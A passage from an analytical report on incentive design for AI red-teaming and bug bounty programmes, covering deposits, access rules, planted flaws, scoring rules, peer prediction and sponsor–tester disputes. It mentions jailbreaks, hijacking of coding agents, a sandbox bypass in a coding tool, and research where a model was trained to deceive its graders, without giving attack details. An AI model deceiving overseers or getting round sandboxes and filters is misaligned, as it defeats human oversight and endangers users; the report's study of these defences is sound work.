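| Newcomer, unusual flaw | 24% | $900 | −$49 |

The deposit costs the veteran about $180 on average and deters the newcomer from reporting her finding, though the sponsor might have learned more from her report than from the veteran's. Valid reports of AI flaws are especially likely to be wrongly rejected, because a model's answers vary and people disagree about what is harmful.

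Deposits also exclude people who can't afford to lose the money, or to do without it while they wait for a decision. A tester with ten reports in the queue would have $12,490 tied up. A sponsor that keeps confiscated deposits profits from rejecting reports, and testers may suspect that this influences its decisions. Giving the money to charity would remove that suspicion.

### Platforms that have charged testers

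Cantina, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, lets sponsors require a deposit from testers. In its example, a tester puts down $100 and gets it back if her report is valid or if the sponsor rejects it as out of scope. She loses it for sending a low-effort or AI-generated report. Cantina's *Deposits for bounty submissions* adds that testers lose the money for exaggerating a flaw's severity or for repeated abuse.

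This protects honest testers much better than a deposit they lose with every rejection. If s is the chance that the reviewer treats a report as spam, the tester's condition becomes:

pR − sd − c > 0

For a $5,000 reward, someone who submits a crude report with a 0.1% chance of acceptance and a 90% chance of being treated as spam loses about $86 on average. Someone who submits a polished guess with a 1% chance of acceptance gains $49 on average if the reviewer takes it for an honest mistake. Cantina's deposit therefore works only against spam that reviewers can recognise, and language models are good at making guesses look polished. Cantina's documentation doesn't say how many deposits it has kept or whether the number of bad reports has fallen.

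Sherlock, another platform for cryptocurrency projects, used to charge testers for invalid findings in its contests but replaced the charge with rules about their record, according to Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria*. The rules for its separate bounty platform still mention deposits. Under those rules, Sherlock neither pays for a publicly known bug nor returns the deposit, so a tester can lose money on a real flaw because she missed an old report of it.

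Stenberg considered charging people to report flaws in curl but decided it was better to drop the bounty. Taking small payments from many countries would have created work, including disputes over refunds, and the charge would have discouraged some people with genuine findings. He didn't rule out charging in the future.

### Making testers earn access

A good record is harder for a spammer to get than $50. Sherlock now withholds a tester's contest payments until at least two of her findings, and at least 20% of all her findings, are valid. It then pays her everything she is owed. The minimum of two is meant to stop people from opening many accounts and sending one report from each. If 1% of a spammer's reports are valid, an account that sends ten of them has only about a 0.4% chance of meeting both conditions.

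The 20% rule is lenient towards testers with a good record. A tester with ten valid findings can submit 40 invalid ones before Sherlock withholds anything, so she has little reason to check her work until she nears the limit.

HackerOne lets sponsors require testers to have a minimum ratio of valid reports, which it calls a signal requirement, and limit how many reports each tester can send in a given period. Laszka and colleagues note that, according to HackerOne, these measures together had cut the share of invalid reports to about 25%. That figure doesn't count the valid reports that sponsors lost because the rules excluded the testers who would have sent them.

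GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) combines a signal requirement with an invitation-only tier. Faced with a growing queue, the company had already urged testers to demonstrate a flaw before reporting it, telling them in GitHub's *Raising the bar* that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. On 27 July it introduced separate rewards for the public and for an invited "VIP" group. A tester can qualify for the group by finding enough flaws at any one level of severity:

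| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub cut public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers who don't yet meet the signal requirement can send up to four reports.

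In effect, GitHub charges newcomers an entry fee by paying them less than VIPs for the same reports. A newcomer who qualifies as a VIP with four medium-severity flaws earns $8,000 for reports that would have earned a VIP $30,000. She needs no savings to qualify, and a spammer can't qualify with invented flaws. However, a newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets $10,000 for information that GitHub would buy from a VIP for at least $30,000, so she has a reason to let a friend in the VIP group submit it and split the money.

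A limit of four reports per account also does little if one person can open many accounts, since someone with 50 accounts can send 200 reports. The limit may also stop an honest newcomer whose first few findings are unusual and puzzle the reviewers.

### Which rule works best?

Laszka and colleagues compared an accuracy requirement, a limit on the number of reports, and a deduction of an amount δ from a tester's earnings for each invalid report. They call the deduction a "validation reward" because a sponsor could instead lower its bounties and pay a bonus for accuracy.

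Before checking a possible flaw, the tester knows there is a 1 − Φ chance that it is false, so checking it saves her an average of δ(1 − Φ) in penalties. If the penalty is $50 and only one in five possible flaws is real, she saves $40, so at $30 an hour she will check anything that takes less than 80 minutes. Possible flaws that take longer to check go to the sponsor unchecked.

The researchers then chose illustrative numbers for the rest of the model. A valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing a report, and a fifth of possible flaws were real. They calculated how much each rule could improve the sponsor's net benefit:

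| Rule | All testers equally good at checking | Some testers worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Penalty per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

With identical testers, an accuracy requirement worked as well as a penalty. The penalty was clearly better when testers differed, because each person could stop checking when it was no longer worth their time. A single accuracy standard forces slow checkers to spend too long checking or send fewer reports. The limit on reports was the riskiest rule because setting it slightly too low or too high lost most of the benefit. When the bounty was low, none of the rules helped, and strict ones drove testers away.

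The percentages depend on invented numbers, and the model leaves out wrongful rejection and fake identities. A program can deduct a penalty from a veteran's $5,000 in pending rewards, but it has nothing to deduct from a new account unless the owner has put down a deposit. It could sensibly give each newcomer a few free reports and take penalties from the earnings of people who already win bounties.

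### Planted flaws

A sponsor can also plant a flaw and pay people to find it. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes this mainly as a way to get more people searching. Testers who look for real flaws may find nothing because none exist. A planted flaw certainly exists, and the sponsor decides how easy it is to find, so a dollar offered for it can attract more effort than a dollar offered for a real one. The sponsor never needs more than one planted flaw, because planted flaws are useful only for attracting testers and the easiest one does that for the least money.

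Their worked example, restated in dollars, has two testers, each with a search cost between $0 and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. There is a 50% chance that the product contains a flaw worth $20,000 to the sponsor. If it does, each tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. The sponsor has a $5,000 budget for rewards.

| How the sponsor uses its budget | A tester searches if her cost is below | Chance that someone finds a real flaw | Sponsor's expected net gain |
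|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 for the real flaw | $1,210 | 5.9% | $880 |
| $3,400 for the real flaw, $1,600 for a planted one that every searcher finds | $2,220 | 10.5% | $1,110 |

Gersbach and colleagues give a split of about $2,860 and $2,140, but under their own formula, this split attracts slightly too much searching. In this example, a planted flaw helps only if the budget is below about $9,400, because a richer sponsor can attract enough testers by paying only for the real flaw. More generally, planting a flaw is most useful to sponsors that have little money, value real flaws highly, or expect them to exist.

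Planted flaws can also help with spam, because the sponsor can give priority to reports from people who have found the planted flaw and so have evidently searched. The easiest flaw to find attracts the most testers, but it is also the easiest for a spammer's software to find, so a sponsor that wants to screen reports needs a harder one. Testers can also tell each other where the planted flaw is.

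A sponsor can also use a planted flaw to estimate how many people are searching. If about half of serious testers would find the flaw and 30 people report it, roughly 60 serious testers are probably searching. If nobody reports it, the absence of other reports is only weak evidence that the product is safe. In Anthropic's test of prototype classifiers, a planted weakness of known difficulty could have helped show whether the 183 testers failed because the classifiers were strong or because the testers gave up early.

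Testers need assurance that the sponsor won't relabel a real flaw as a planted one to pay less for it, or advertise a planted flaw that doesn't exist. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the sponsor publish a cryptographic commitment to the planted flaw before the search begins. The commitment hides the flaw until the sponsor reveals it and prevents the sponsor from changing it in the meantime. A notary could do the same job. With an AI system, the sponsor should plant the flaw in a separate test copy, because attackers could exploit a flaw planted in a public model.

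## Paying for honest estimates and judgements

Besides evidence, a report of an AI flaw usually includes the tester's claims about how often the attack works and how harmful the result is. The tester may know more about both than the reviewer. The sponsor can check how often the attack works by rerunning it, but that won't settle how harmful the output is, because people disagree about harm and no later event proves one of them right. A payment rule that produces honest claims about one of these won't necessarily work for the other.

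### Claims the sponsor can test

Suppose a tester believes her attack works 60% of the time. If the sponsor uses her estimate to choose among several severity tiers, she has a reason to write 90%. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's 50% also rewards exaggeration. A tester whose attack works 40% of the time earns nothing by admitting it, but if she claims 50%, the attack may succeed by chance when the reviewer tries it.

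A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability estimate that is highest on average when the estimate is honest. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the tester reports a probability r and the sponsor runs one fresh trial. If x is 1 when the trial succeeds and 0 when it fails, she receives, in dollars:

100 × (1 − (x − r)²)

If she honestly reports 60%, she gets $84 after a success and $64 after a failure. If she claims 90%, she gets $99 or $19. Her average payments are:

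- Honest report of 60%: 0.6 × $84 + 0.4 × $64 = $76
- Claim of 90%: 0.6 × $99 + 0.4 × $19 = $67

The same holds for any belief. If p is the probability she really believes, her average payment is:

100 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. Overstating or understating the rate by 30 points costs her $100 × 0.3² = $9.

The result depends on squaring the distance between x and r. If the sponsor subtracted the distance itself, an honest report of 60% would earn $52 on average, while a claim of 100% would earn $60. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists two other proper rules, the spherical and the logarithmic. The logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for someone who claims to be certain and is wrong, so the quadratic rule is easier to budget for.

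The rule also pays testers to check their work. Suppose a tester thinks her attack is equally likely to work every time or only 20% of the time. If she reports 60%, she earns $76 on average. If she first finds out which it is, she earns $92 on average, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than $16 worth of her time.

### Paying for accuracy without paying for duds

On its own, the quadratic rule pays testers for accurate estimates, not for finding flaws. A tester earns $100 for a prompt that never works if she correctly gives it a 0% chance. If she had an attack that works 60% of the time, she could deliberately disable it, report 0%, and earn $24 more on average.

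To prevent this, the sponsor can pay only for improvements on its own estimate, s, which it fixes before it sees hers:

100 × ((x − s)² − (x − r)²)

Her report doesn't affect the first term, so she still earns the most on average by reporting honestly, and that average is 100 × (p − s)². If the sponsor assumes that a typical submission works 5% of the time, an honest report of 60% earns her $30.25 on average, while correctly reporting that a submission never works earns 25 cents. However, she loses $35.75 if she reports 60% and the one trial fails. The sponsor would have to take that from a deposit or from her reward for the flaw itself.

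The rest of her reward must not depend on her estimate. If the sponsor pays even $10 more for a claimed 90% than for a claimed 60%, exaggeration becomes profitable again, because she loses only $9 under the scoring rule. The sponsor should therefore base the main reward on its own trials.

Risk aversion can also distort estimates. Under the original formula, a tester who reports 50% receives $75 whatever happens, only $1 less than the average payment for an honest report, so a cautious tester may choose 50%. The sponsor can reduce this distortion by averaging the score over many trials or by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

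### Paying judges to agree

A sponsor can ask several people to judge how harmful an output is, but a flat fee gives them no financial reason to read carefully. Peer prediction pays for each judgement according to how it relates to other people's judgements, so the sponsor doesn't need to know the right answer.

The simplest version pays two judges when they agree. Suppose each judge sees harm in 30% of cases, and when one sees harm, the other does too 60% of the time. They both see harm in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of cases, and neither sees it in 58%. Honest judges therefore agree 76% of the time, but they would agree every time, and earn more, if both answered "harmless" without reading anything.

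Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway, which they measure by comparing one judge's answer on one case with the other judge's answer on a different case. Honest judges agree across different cases with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so only 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.18 of their agreement comes from looking at the same output.

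| What the two judges do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement across different cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "harmless" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both answer "harmful" at random 30% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always answers "harmless" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both read carefully, then give the opposite answer | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

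Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest judging is an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by changing her behaviour alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Another equilibrium can pay the same, as the last row shows. They add that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted judge will rate each case.

If reading a case takes $2 worth of a judge's time, the sponsor has to pay at least $2 ÷ 0.18, or about $11, per point. The sponsor then pays about $2 per case on average, but a judge can lose $11 on a single case. Adding one point to every score, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, prevents negative payments but raises the average to about $13 per case.

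The incentive is also weak when harm is rare. In their model, two judges with the same accuracy, a, each score an average of 2 × (2a − 1)² × h × (1 − h), where h is the share of cases that are actually harmful. At 90% accuracy, the average score is 0.32 if half the cases are harmful but only about 0.025 if 2% are. To cover the same $2 of effort, the sponsor would have to pay roughly $80 per point instead of $6.25.

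### Scoring what an answer predicts

The original method, by Miller and colleagues, combines peer prediction with a proper scoring rule. The judge reports only what she saw. The sponsor uses her report to calculate the probability that another judge, the reference judge, saw harm, and scores that probability against the reference judge's report.

In the running example, an answer of "harmful" becomes a prediction of 60% and an answer of "harmless" becomes 17%. Under the quadratic rule, a judge who sees harm earns $76 on average if she reports it and about $58 if she doesn't. A judge who sees no harm earns about $86 on average if she answers "harmless" and $67 if she answers "harmful". Judges don't have to calculate anything themselves, but they do have to trust the sponsor's calculations.

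This helps most when a judge's own opinion is unusual. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a reviewer who had a bad experience with a product still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one. Paying her just for agreeing with the next reviewer would push her to report a good experience. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

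The method only makes honesty the best choice for a judge who expects the others to be honest. If both judges in the running example always answer "harmless", they earn about $97 each, compared with an average of about $83 for honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a proof that with two judges, one yes-or-no question and no information beyond their answers, some uninformative pair of strategies always pays more than honesty. The sponsor also has to know the 30% and the 60% in advance, which it probably won't for a new kind of attack.

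### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum gets the missing numbers from the judges. It asks each judge for her own answer and for the percentage of other judges who will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted, and adds a separate score for accurate predictions. The first part is:

log (actual share giving the answer ÷ geometric average of the predicted shares)

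Suppose 40 of 100 judges call an output harmful. Those 40 predicted that 60% of judges would call it harmful, and the other 60 judges predicted 17%. The geometric average of the predictions is about 28%, so "harmful" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 0.35. By the same calculation, "harmless" scores about −0.03, even though most judges chose it.

Honest answers earn more because people tend to treat their own reaction as evidence about everyone else's. A judge who sees harm therefore expects other judges to underestimate the share of people who will say "harmful". This gives her a reason to report her opinion even when it is unpopular.

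The method needs many judges. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this research, points out that if a judge predicts that one person in 16 will give an answer, the sponsor needs at least 16 answers to check her. Researchers have adapted it for as few as two or three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that in one small-group version, judges can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer without looking at what they are judging.

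### Few judges and mixed cases

A red-teaming sponsor rarely has 16 judges for each case, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's method is the most practical of the three. It can work with two judges per case if each judge reviews several cases. It also assumes that every case is equally likely to be harmful before anyone reads it.

That assumption does not hold for red-teaming reports. Suppose half of the reports are about biology and half are about rude language. Two lazy judges mark every biology report "harmful" and every other report "harmless". They always agree when judging the same report and agree half the time when judging different reports, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two honest judges who also mark half of the reports "harmful", but agree on only 80% of all reports, score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The sponsor can fix this by comparing biology reports only with other biology reports, but it has to anticipate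 every feature that judges could use as a shortcut, including the tester's name and the length of the report.

The judges must also have no stake in the result. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a restaurant reviewer who wants to send customers to one restaurant. A score worth $11 won't much influence a judge whose friend will earn $5,000 if the panel calls an output harmful.

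### When judges really disagree

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each case has a right answer and that a careful judge is more likely than not to find it. These assumptions don't hold for many judgements of harm, such as those at DEF CON that depended on culture or law.

Imagine ten judges, eight from one country and two from another. Two judges from the same country score 0.18 together on average. Across countries their opinions are unrelated, so they score zero. If the sponsor pairs judges at random, the average scores are:

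- Honest judge from the larger group: 7/9 × 0.18 = 0.14
- Honest judge from the smaller group: 1/9 × 0.18 = 0.02
- Judge from the smaller group who perfectly imitates the larger group: 8/9 × 0.18 = 0.16

The sponsor may have recruited the two judges to learn what the other eight would miss, but it pays them eight times as much for hiding what they notice as for reporting it. Pairing judges within each country would restore their incentive to be honest. But the sponsor would need to know which differences between people matter, and two people who are always paired together can easily collude.

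A sponsor cannot use a payment rule to decide whose view of harm to adopt, but can keep the answers separate by group. If eight of ten judges call an output harmless, a majority vote rates it safe, even if the two who call it harmful are the only judges from a smaller group.

### Collusion and shared AI models

Subtracting agreement across cases stops judges from giving one answer to everything, but it doesn't stop them from coordinating on something they can both see. If two judges agree to mark odd-numbered cases "harmful" and even-numbered ones "harmless", they score 0.5, nearly three times the honest score in the running example. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that judges don't know who else is rating their cases. A sponsor can assign cases at random, but that does little to prevent coordination if one person runs several accounts.

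Judges can also coordinate unintentionally by asking the same AI model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, used language models to cheat when summarising text. Two judges who copy the same model agree on every case, and ordinary peer prediction rewards them for agreeing.

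To deter copying, Zhang and colleagues have the sponsor put the same questions to an AI model and sort the cases by its answers. The sponsor then subtracts agreement across different cases only when the model gave those cases the same answer. Among the cases the model calls harmful, two judges who copy the model agree as often across different cases as on the same case, so they score zero. Honest judges still score above zero if they notice differences that the model misses. The sponsor therefore pays people for what they add to the model's answers.

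Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective judgements and five language models. When the judge and the sponsor used the same model, people's honest answers were more closely related than copied ones, after controlling for the sponsor's own set of model answers. That is enough to catch someone who copies a model on some cases and works honestly on the rest, but not someone who does the work and then mixes her own answers with the model's more cleverly. The researchers think catching her may require checking many answers against the truth. A judge who consults a very different model from the sponsor's could also escape detection.

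### How people respond

Experiments give little support to the idea that people will settle on honesty because it is an equilibrium in theory. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had nearly 2,000 people play a game in which each secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and said which it was. In most versions, the researchers paid players using a method closely related to that of Miller and colleagues.

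In the first version, honest players could expect $0.91, but players in a group that always claimed to have M&M's earned $1.50 each. By the end, about 46% of groups were doing that and only about 5% had settled on honesty. In another version, players earned $0.15 for giving the same answer every time and $0.50 for honesty. Hardly any groups settled on a single answer, but none settled on honesty. When the researchers paid a flat $0.90 per round instead, two-thirds of players told the truth throughout.

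The comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. Its players could learn from 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners, while those on flat pay played alone. Telling the truth also took no effort, whereas a judge of harm has to read and think. Flat pay would probably look worse if honesty took effort. Still, the experiment shows that a sponsor can remove the reward for lazy answers without getting honest ones.

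The Bayesian truth serum appears to do better, but most studies of it test the effect of telling people that honesty will earn them the most. According to the 2024 review, researchers usually say this without explaining the scoring. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who actually donated gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%, or 47% if they were told that honesty would pay. In a study of how well ordinary people rate online content, the same kind of statement produced more accurate ratings than a proper scoring rule did.

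The statement alone may have produced the effect, without the formula. But one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the statement and only showed people their scores, and they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This is some evidence that the scoring itself works. A sponsor shouldn't rely on the statement alone, because it is true only if the other judges are honest and the method's assumptions hold, and professional testers are likely to look for cases where they don't.

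### Peer prediction with language models

Recent work uses language models to apply peer prediction to written answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a small model, the "expert", to predict somebody else's answer:

log (probability of the other answer, given this one) − log (probability of the other answer)

In the running example, hearing that one judge sees harm raises the probability that the other does from 30% to 60%, which scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. If everyone always says "harmless", the expert can predict that without help, and the score is zero.

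Qiu and colleagues trained a language model to deceive, then restored most of its lost accuracy by retraining it to prefer high-scoring answers, even though the expert model was about one-sixtieth of its size. Using a larger model to grade the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, such graders did worse than random guessing when grading deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This is a warning for sponsors that want to use a language model to grade open-ended reports, although a human tester's report may mislead a grader in different ways.

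The method is less reliable on single answers. Depending on the pair of models, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, so a sponsor should average many answers before withholding anyone's pay. The method is also vulnerable to dishonest groups. With one expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher once two of the four were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher in that case, but results were mixed when three were deceptive.

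Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80 across topics) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so more accurate answers tended to score lower. Judging harm is probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains close to the best strategy when participants start with different beliefs, if there are enough participants. With fairly mild differences on a yes-or-no question, their formula can require more than 600 participants and as many experts. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a panel of five, though smaller numbers than the formula requires might be enough in practice.

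### What sponsors do instead

Nothing in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google terms described earlier suggests that the companies pay testers for accurate estimates or score judges against one another, though they may not publish all the details of how they assess reports. AI programmes tend to use panels, staff and automatic graders. A panel reviewed the DEF CON reports, and Anthropic grades answers to its biology questions against a private rubric. Contests with a clear goal, such as making an email assistant send a message, can use software to check whether an attack succeeded.

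A sponsor with a panel it trusts can make a judgement testable by asking testers to predict the panel's verdict. It can then pay them by the quadratic rule, with x equal to 1 if the panel calls the output harmful. Miller and colleagues note that a system with its own source of information can simply pay people for predicting that information. Because testers reveal what they think the panel will say rather than what they think themselves, this method helps to sort reports but won't correct the panel's blind spots.

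A sponsor can also check a sample of each judge's work. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as wasteful on a large scale, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a simple system of occasional checks by trusted evaluators gave stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction methods and needed fewer checks.

The cost depends partly on which cases the sponsor checks. Suppose it checks one case in ten and pays a bonus when the judge matches the trusted answer. A careful judge matches 90% of the time and spends $2 worth of effort per case. If 30% of the checked cases are harmful, a judge who always answers "harmless" matches 70% of the time, so the bonus has to exceed:

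$2 ÷ (0.1 × (0.9 − 0.7)) = $100

If half of the checked cases are harmful, the lazy judge matches only 50% of the time, and a bonus of just over $50 is enough. The sponsor can reach that share by adding outputs that its experts have already agreed are harmful, as long as judges can't tell them from ordinary cases.

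## When testers withhold findings and sponsors underpay

A tester who finds a flaw can wait for a better offer, sell the flaw, publish it, or report only part of what she knows. The sponsor can also cheat, because it reads the report before deciding what to pay. A tester who expects the sponsor to underpay her has more reason to withhold findings.

### Reporting now or waiting

Suppose a sponsor pays $10,000 for a flaw today, and a contest in 20 weeks will pay $30,000 for the same flaw. Each week there is some chance, h, that another tester reports the flaw or the sponsor fixes it. Waiting pays better if:

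(1 − h)²⁰ × $30,000 > $10,000

Reporting now and waiting for the contest are worth the same when the weekly risk, h, is about 5.3%. Waiting is worth about $20,000 at 2% a week, but only about $3,600 at 10%. If other testers are saving the same flaw for the contest, the weekly risk is low and waiting looks attractive, but several people then submit the same entry.

Google's Pwnium contest gave people one day a year to demonstrate attacks on its Chrome software at a security conference. Willis (2015), in *Pwnium V*, explained that anyone who found a prize-worthy attack would very probably save it for the contest, while users remained at risk. Testers who waited also risked Google fixing the bug or hearing about it from someone else first, the company told SecurityWeek (2015). Google replaced the event with rewards of up to $50,000 that were available all year. But one sponsor can't remove every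 reason to wait. A rival contest, Pwn2Own, was offering half a million dollars in prizes the following month.

OpenAI doubled the reward for its biology bounty in July 2026. A tester who had held back a jailbreak since the spring could have earned more by waiting, but after 27 July only if the jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.6. New models probably make many held-back jailbreaks worthless, which gives testers a reason to report quickly.

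If a sponsor briefly raises its rewards at each release to bring testers back, it also gives them a reason to hold findings until then. To discourage this, it could pay the higher rate only for flaws that aren't in the previous version. It could also promise to top up earlier payments if it raises the reward within, say, six months.

### Selling, publishing or revealing part

A tester has reason to sell a flaw to an attacker if the price exceeds the reward for reporting it by enough to outweigh her legal risk and her reluctance to cause harm. That reluctance probably stops most testers from selling. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market.

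Testers have more reason to publish a finding than to report it to the sponsor when the sponsor pays little or nothing, or when accepting the reward means giving up the right to publish. Publishing can win them attention or force the sponsor to fix the problem quickly.

Revealing only part of a finding is harder for a sponsor to detect. Suppose a tester has a method that produces one working jailbreak after another, and the sponsor pays $1,000 for each. She submits one prompt and keeps the method to herself. If each repair has a 50% chance of blocking the whole method, she can expect to earn:

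$1,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = $2,000

To make full disclosure worthwhile, the sponsor therefore has to offer more than $2,000 for the method, ignoring the time she spends on extra reports. The sponsor can also reduce what she gains by holding back by looking for the cause of each jailbreak instead of just blocking the prompt.

### Insiders with outside partners

An employee who knows about an unfixed flaw can tell a friend, who reports it and shares the reward. A programmer can even leave a flaw in place for the friend to find. Suppose they split a $10,000 reward equally and the employee would lose $100,000 if the company caught and fired her. The scheme pays if her chance of being caught is below 5%. With a $100,000 reward, that threshold rises to 50%, so a sponsor that raises its top rewards also needs better internal controls.

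People who handle reports can also misuse them for profit. In 2022, HackerOne discovered that one of its employees had copied testers' reports and submitted them to customers under another name. Vice reports that some customers paid. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers outside the platform, according to The Stack (2022). HackerOne investigated after a customer doubted that two people had found the same flaw independently. The original testers kept their bounties, and HackerOne promised better logging, more staff to watch for insider threats, stricter screening of new hires, and tighter separation of data, according to Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain*.

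This employee copied existing reports, so the copies could be compared with the originals. An employee who tips off a friend before anyone has written the flaw down leaves much less evidence. Sponsors can make this harder by requiring staff to log flaws as soon as they find them, recording who reads each entry, and checking whether the same outsiders keep reporting flaws that one employee knew about. They should also bar employees and their close associates from collecting rewards, though a ban does little against associates the sponsor doesn't know about.

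### What testers expect from sponsors

Once a sponsor has read a report, it has what it wanted to buy. It can then say that it already knew about the flaw, or that the flaw is minor or out of scope. The tester can't take the information back and usually can't check what the sponsor knew.

Such doubts lower the value of every advertised reward. In the contest example, if the weekly risk is 6%, waiting is worth about $8,700, so a tester who trusts the sponsor takes the $10,000 now. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the sponsor will find a reason not to pay, a prompt report is worth only $6,000. She is then better off waiting, provided she trusts the contest's organisers more than the sponsor.

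*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) gives the best evidence here on what discourages testers, though it covers software bounties. The researchers asked 56 testers to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the listed factors, and interviewed 24. Of the 16 difficulties, slow or missing replies ranked first and disappointing rewards second, followed by unclear scope, poor support from platforms, and duplicate reports. Sixteen of the interviewees recalled disagreeing with a sponsor's assessment, and five believed that companies might trick testers to avoid paying them.

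Two survey respondents said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument about scope. Another said that frustration with sponsors made exploiting bugs more attractive. These are only a few people, and the survey didn't track who left a programme. It also missed anyone who had already left because of bad experiences.

### Disputes over AI reports

Some of the best-documented AI bounty disputes involve Aonan Guan, a security researcher who showed that outsiders could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Anthropic paid him $100 for a flaw it rated critical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. GitHub first called his finding a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid him $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

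A $100 payment for a critical flaw looks very low, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its terms, since The Next Web doesn't report what reward those terms promised. GitHub's reversal is better evidence that a sponsor's first answer can be wrong. None of the companies published a warning or gave the flaws CVE numbers, which identify them in the public catalogue that security scanners use, so people running old versions might not have known they were at risk.

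Guan later reported a way to bypass the network restrictions on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. The company told SecurityWeek that it published the fix on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March, before he submitted his report on 3 April (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version. If the published code fixes the flaw, Anthropic was entitled to call his report a duplicate, and anyone can check the date. Guan's other complaint, that Anthropic never told users about the flaw, doesn't depend on who found it first.

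Sometimes a tester gets no decision. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging such reports, because a written record could help someone prove negligence. Companies do have that incentive, but too few staff to handle reports would explain the silence just as well.

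### How a sponsor can make its promises credible

A published reward table is the simplest commitment a sponsor can make. In the survey of bug hunters, it mattered almost as much as the reward itself when they chose a programme. It stops a sponsor from setting a price after reading the report, but not from assigning the flaw to a lower-paying row. Sponsors can limit this by publishing the grading criteria and examples of past decisions, including rejections, so that testers can contest a low reward by citing a similar report that earned more.

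A sponsor can show that it already knew about a flaw by using the same kind of cryptographic commitment that Gersbach and colleagues suggest for planted flaws. Its staff write up each flaw they find, and the sponsor publishes a dated digital fingerprint of the document. When a tester reports the flaw, the sponsor shows her the document and she checks that it matches the fingerprint. This log of known flaws would also help expose insiders. Somebody still has to decide whether two flaws are the same, because a sponsor could write something as vague as "the filter sometimes fails in long chats" and claim that it covers half of all reports.

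Platforms offer mediation, but they generally can't overrule a sponsor. Eight of the people interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* viewed mediation negatively and five viewed it positively. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to count each such case in published statistics. That seems a good compromise for companies that won't give up the final decision.

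A sponsor could also pay before it learns how an attack works. It would deposit the reward with a third party that hosts a copy of the model. The tester would run her jailbreak there on questions she hadn't seen. If it worked, the third party would release the money and then pass the jailbreak to the sponsor. Few companies are likely to hand over a copy of an unreleased model. They could more easily pay part of the reward as soon as they reproduce a flaw and the rest after grading it.

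Publication deadlines give testers some leverage, because a sponsor that ignores a report knows the tester will eventually make it public. In software, testers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days. A deadline set in advance is very different from a demand for money in return for silence. HackerOne says research done for extortion isn't in good faith and gets no legal protection.

### Legal protection for testers

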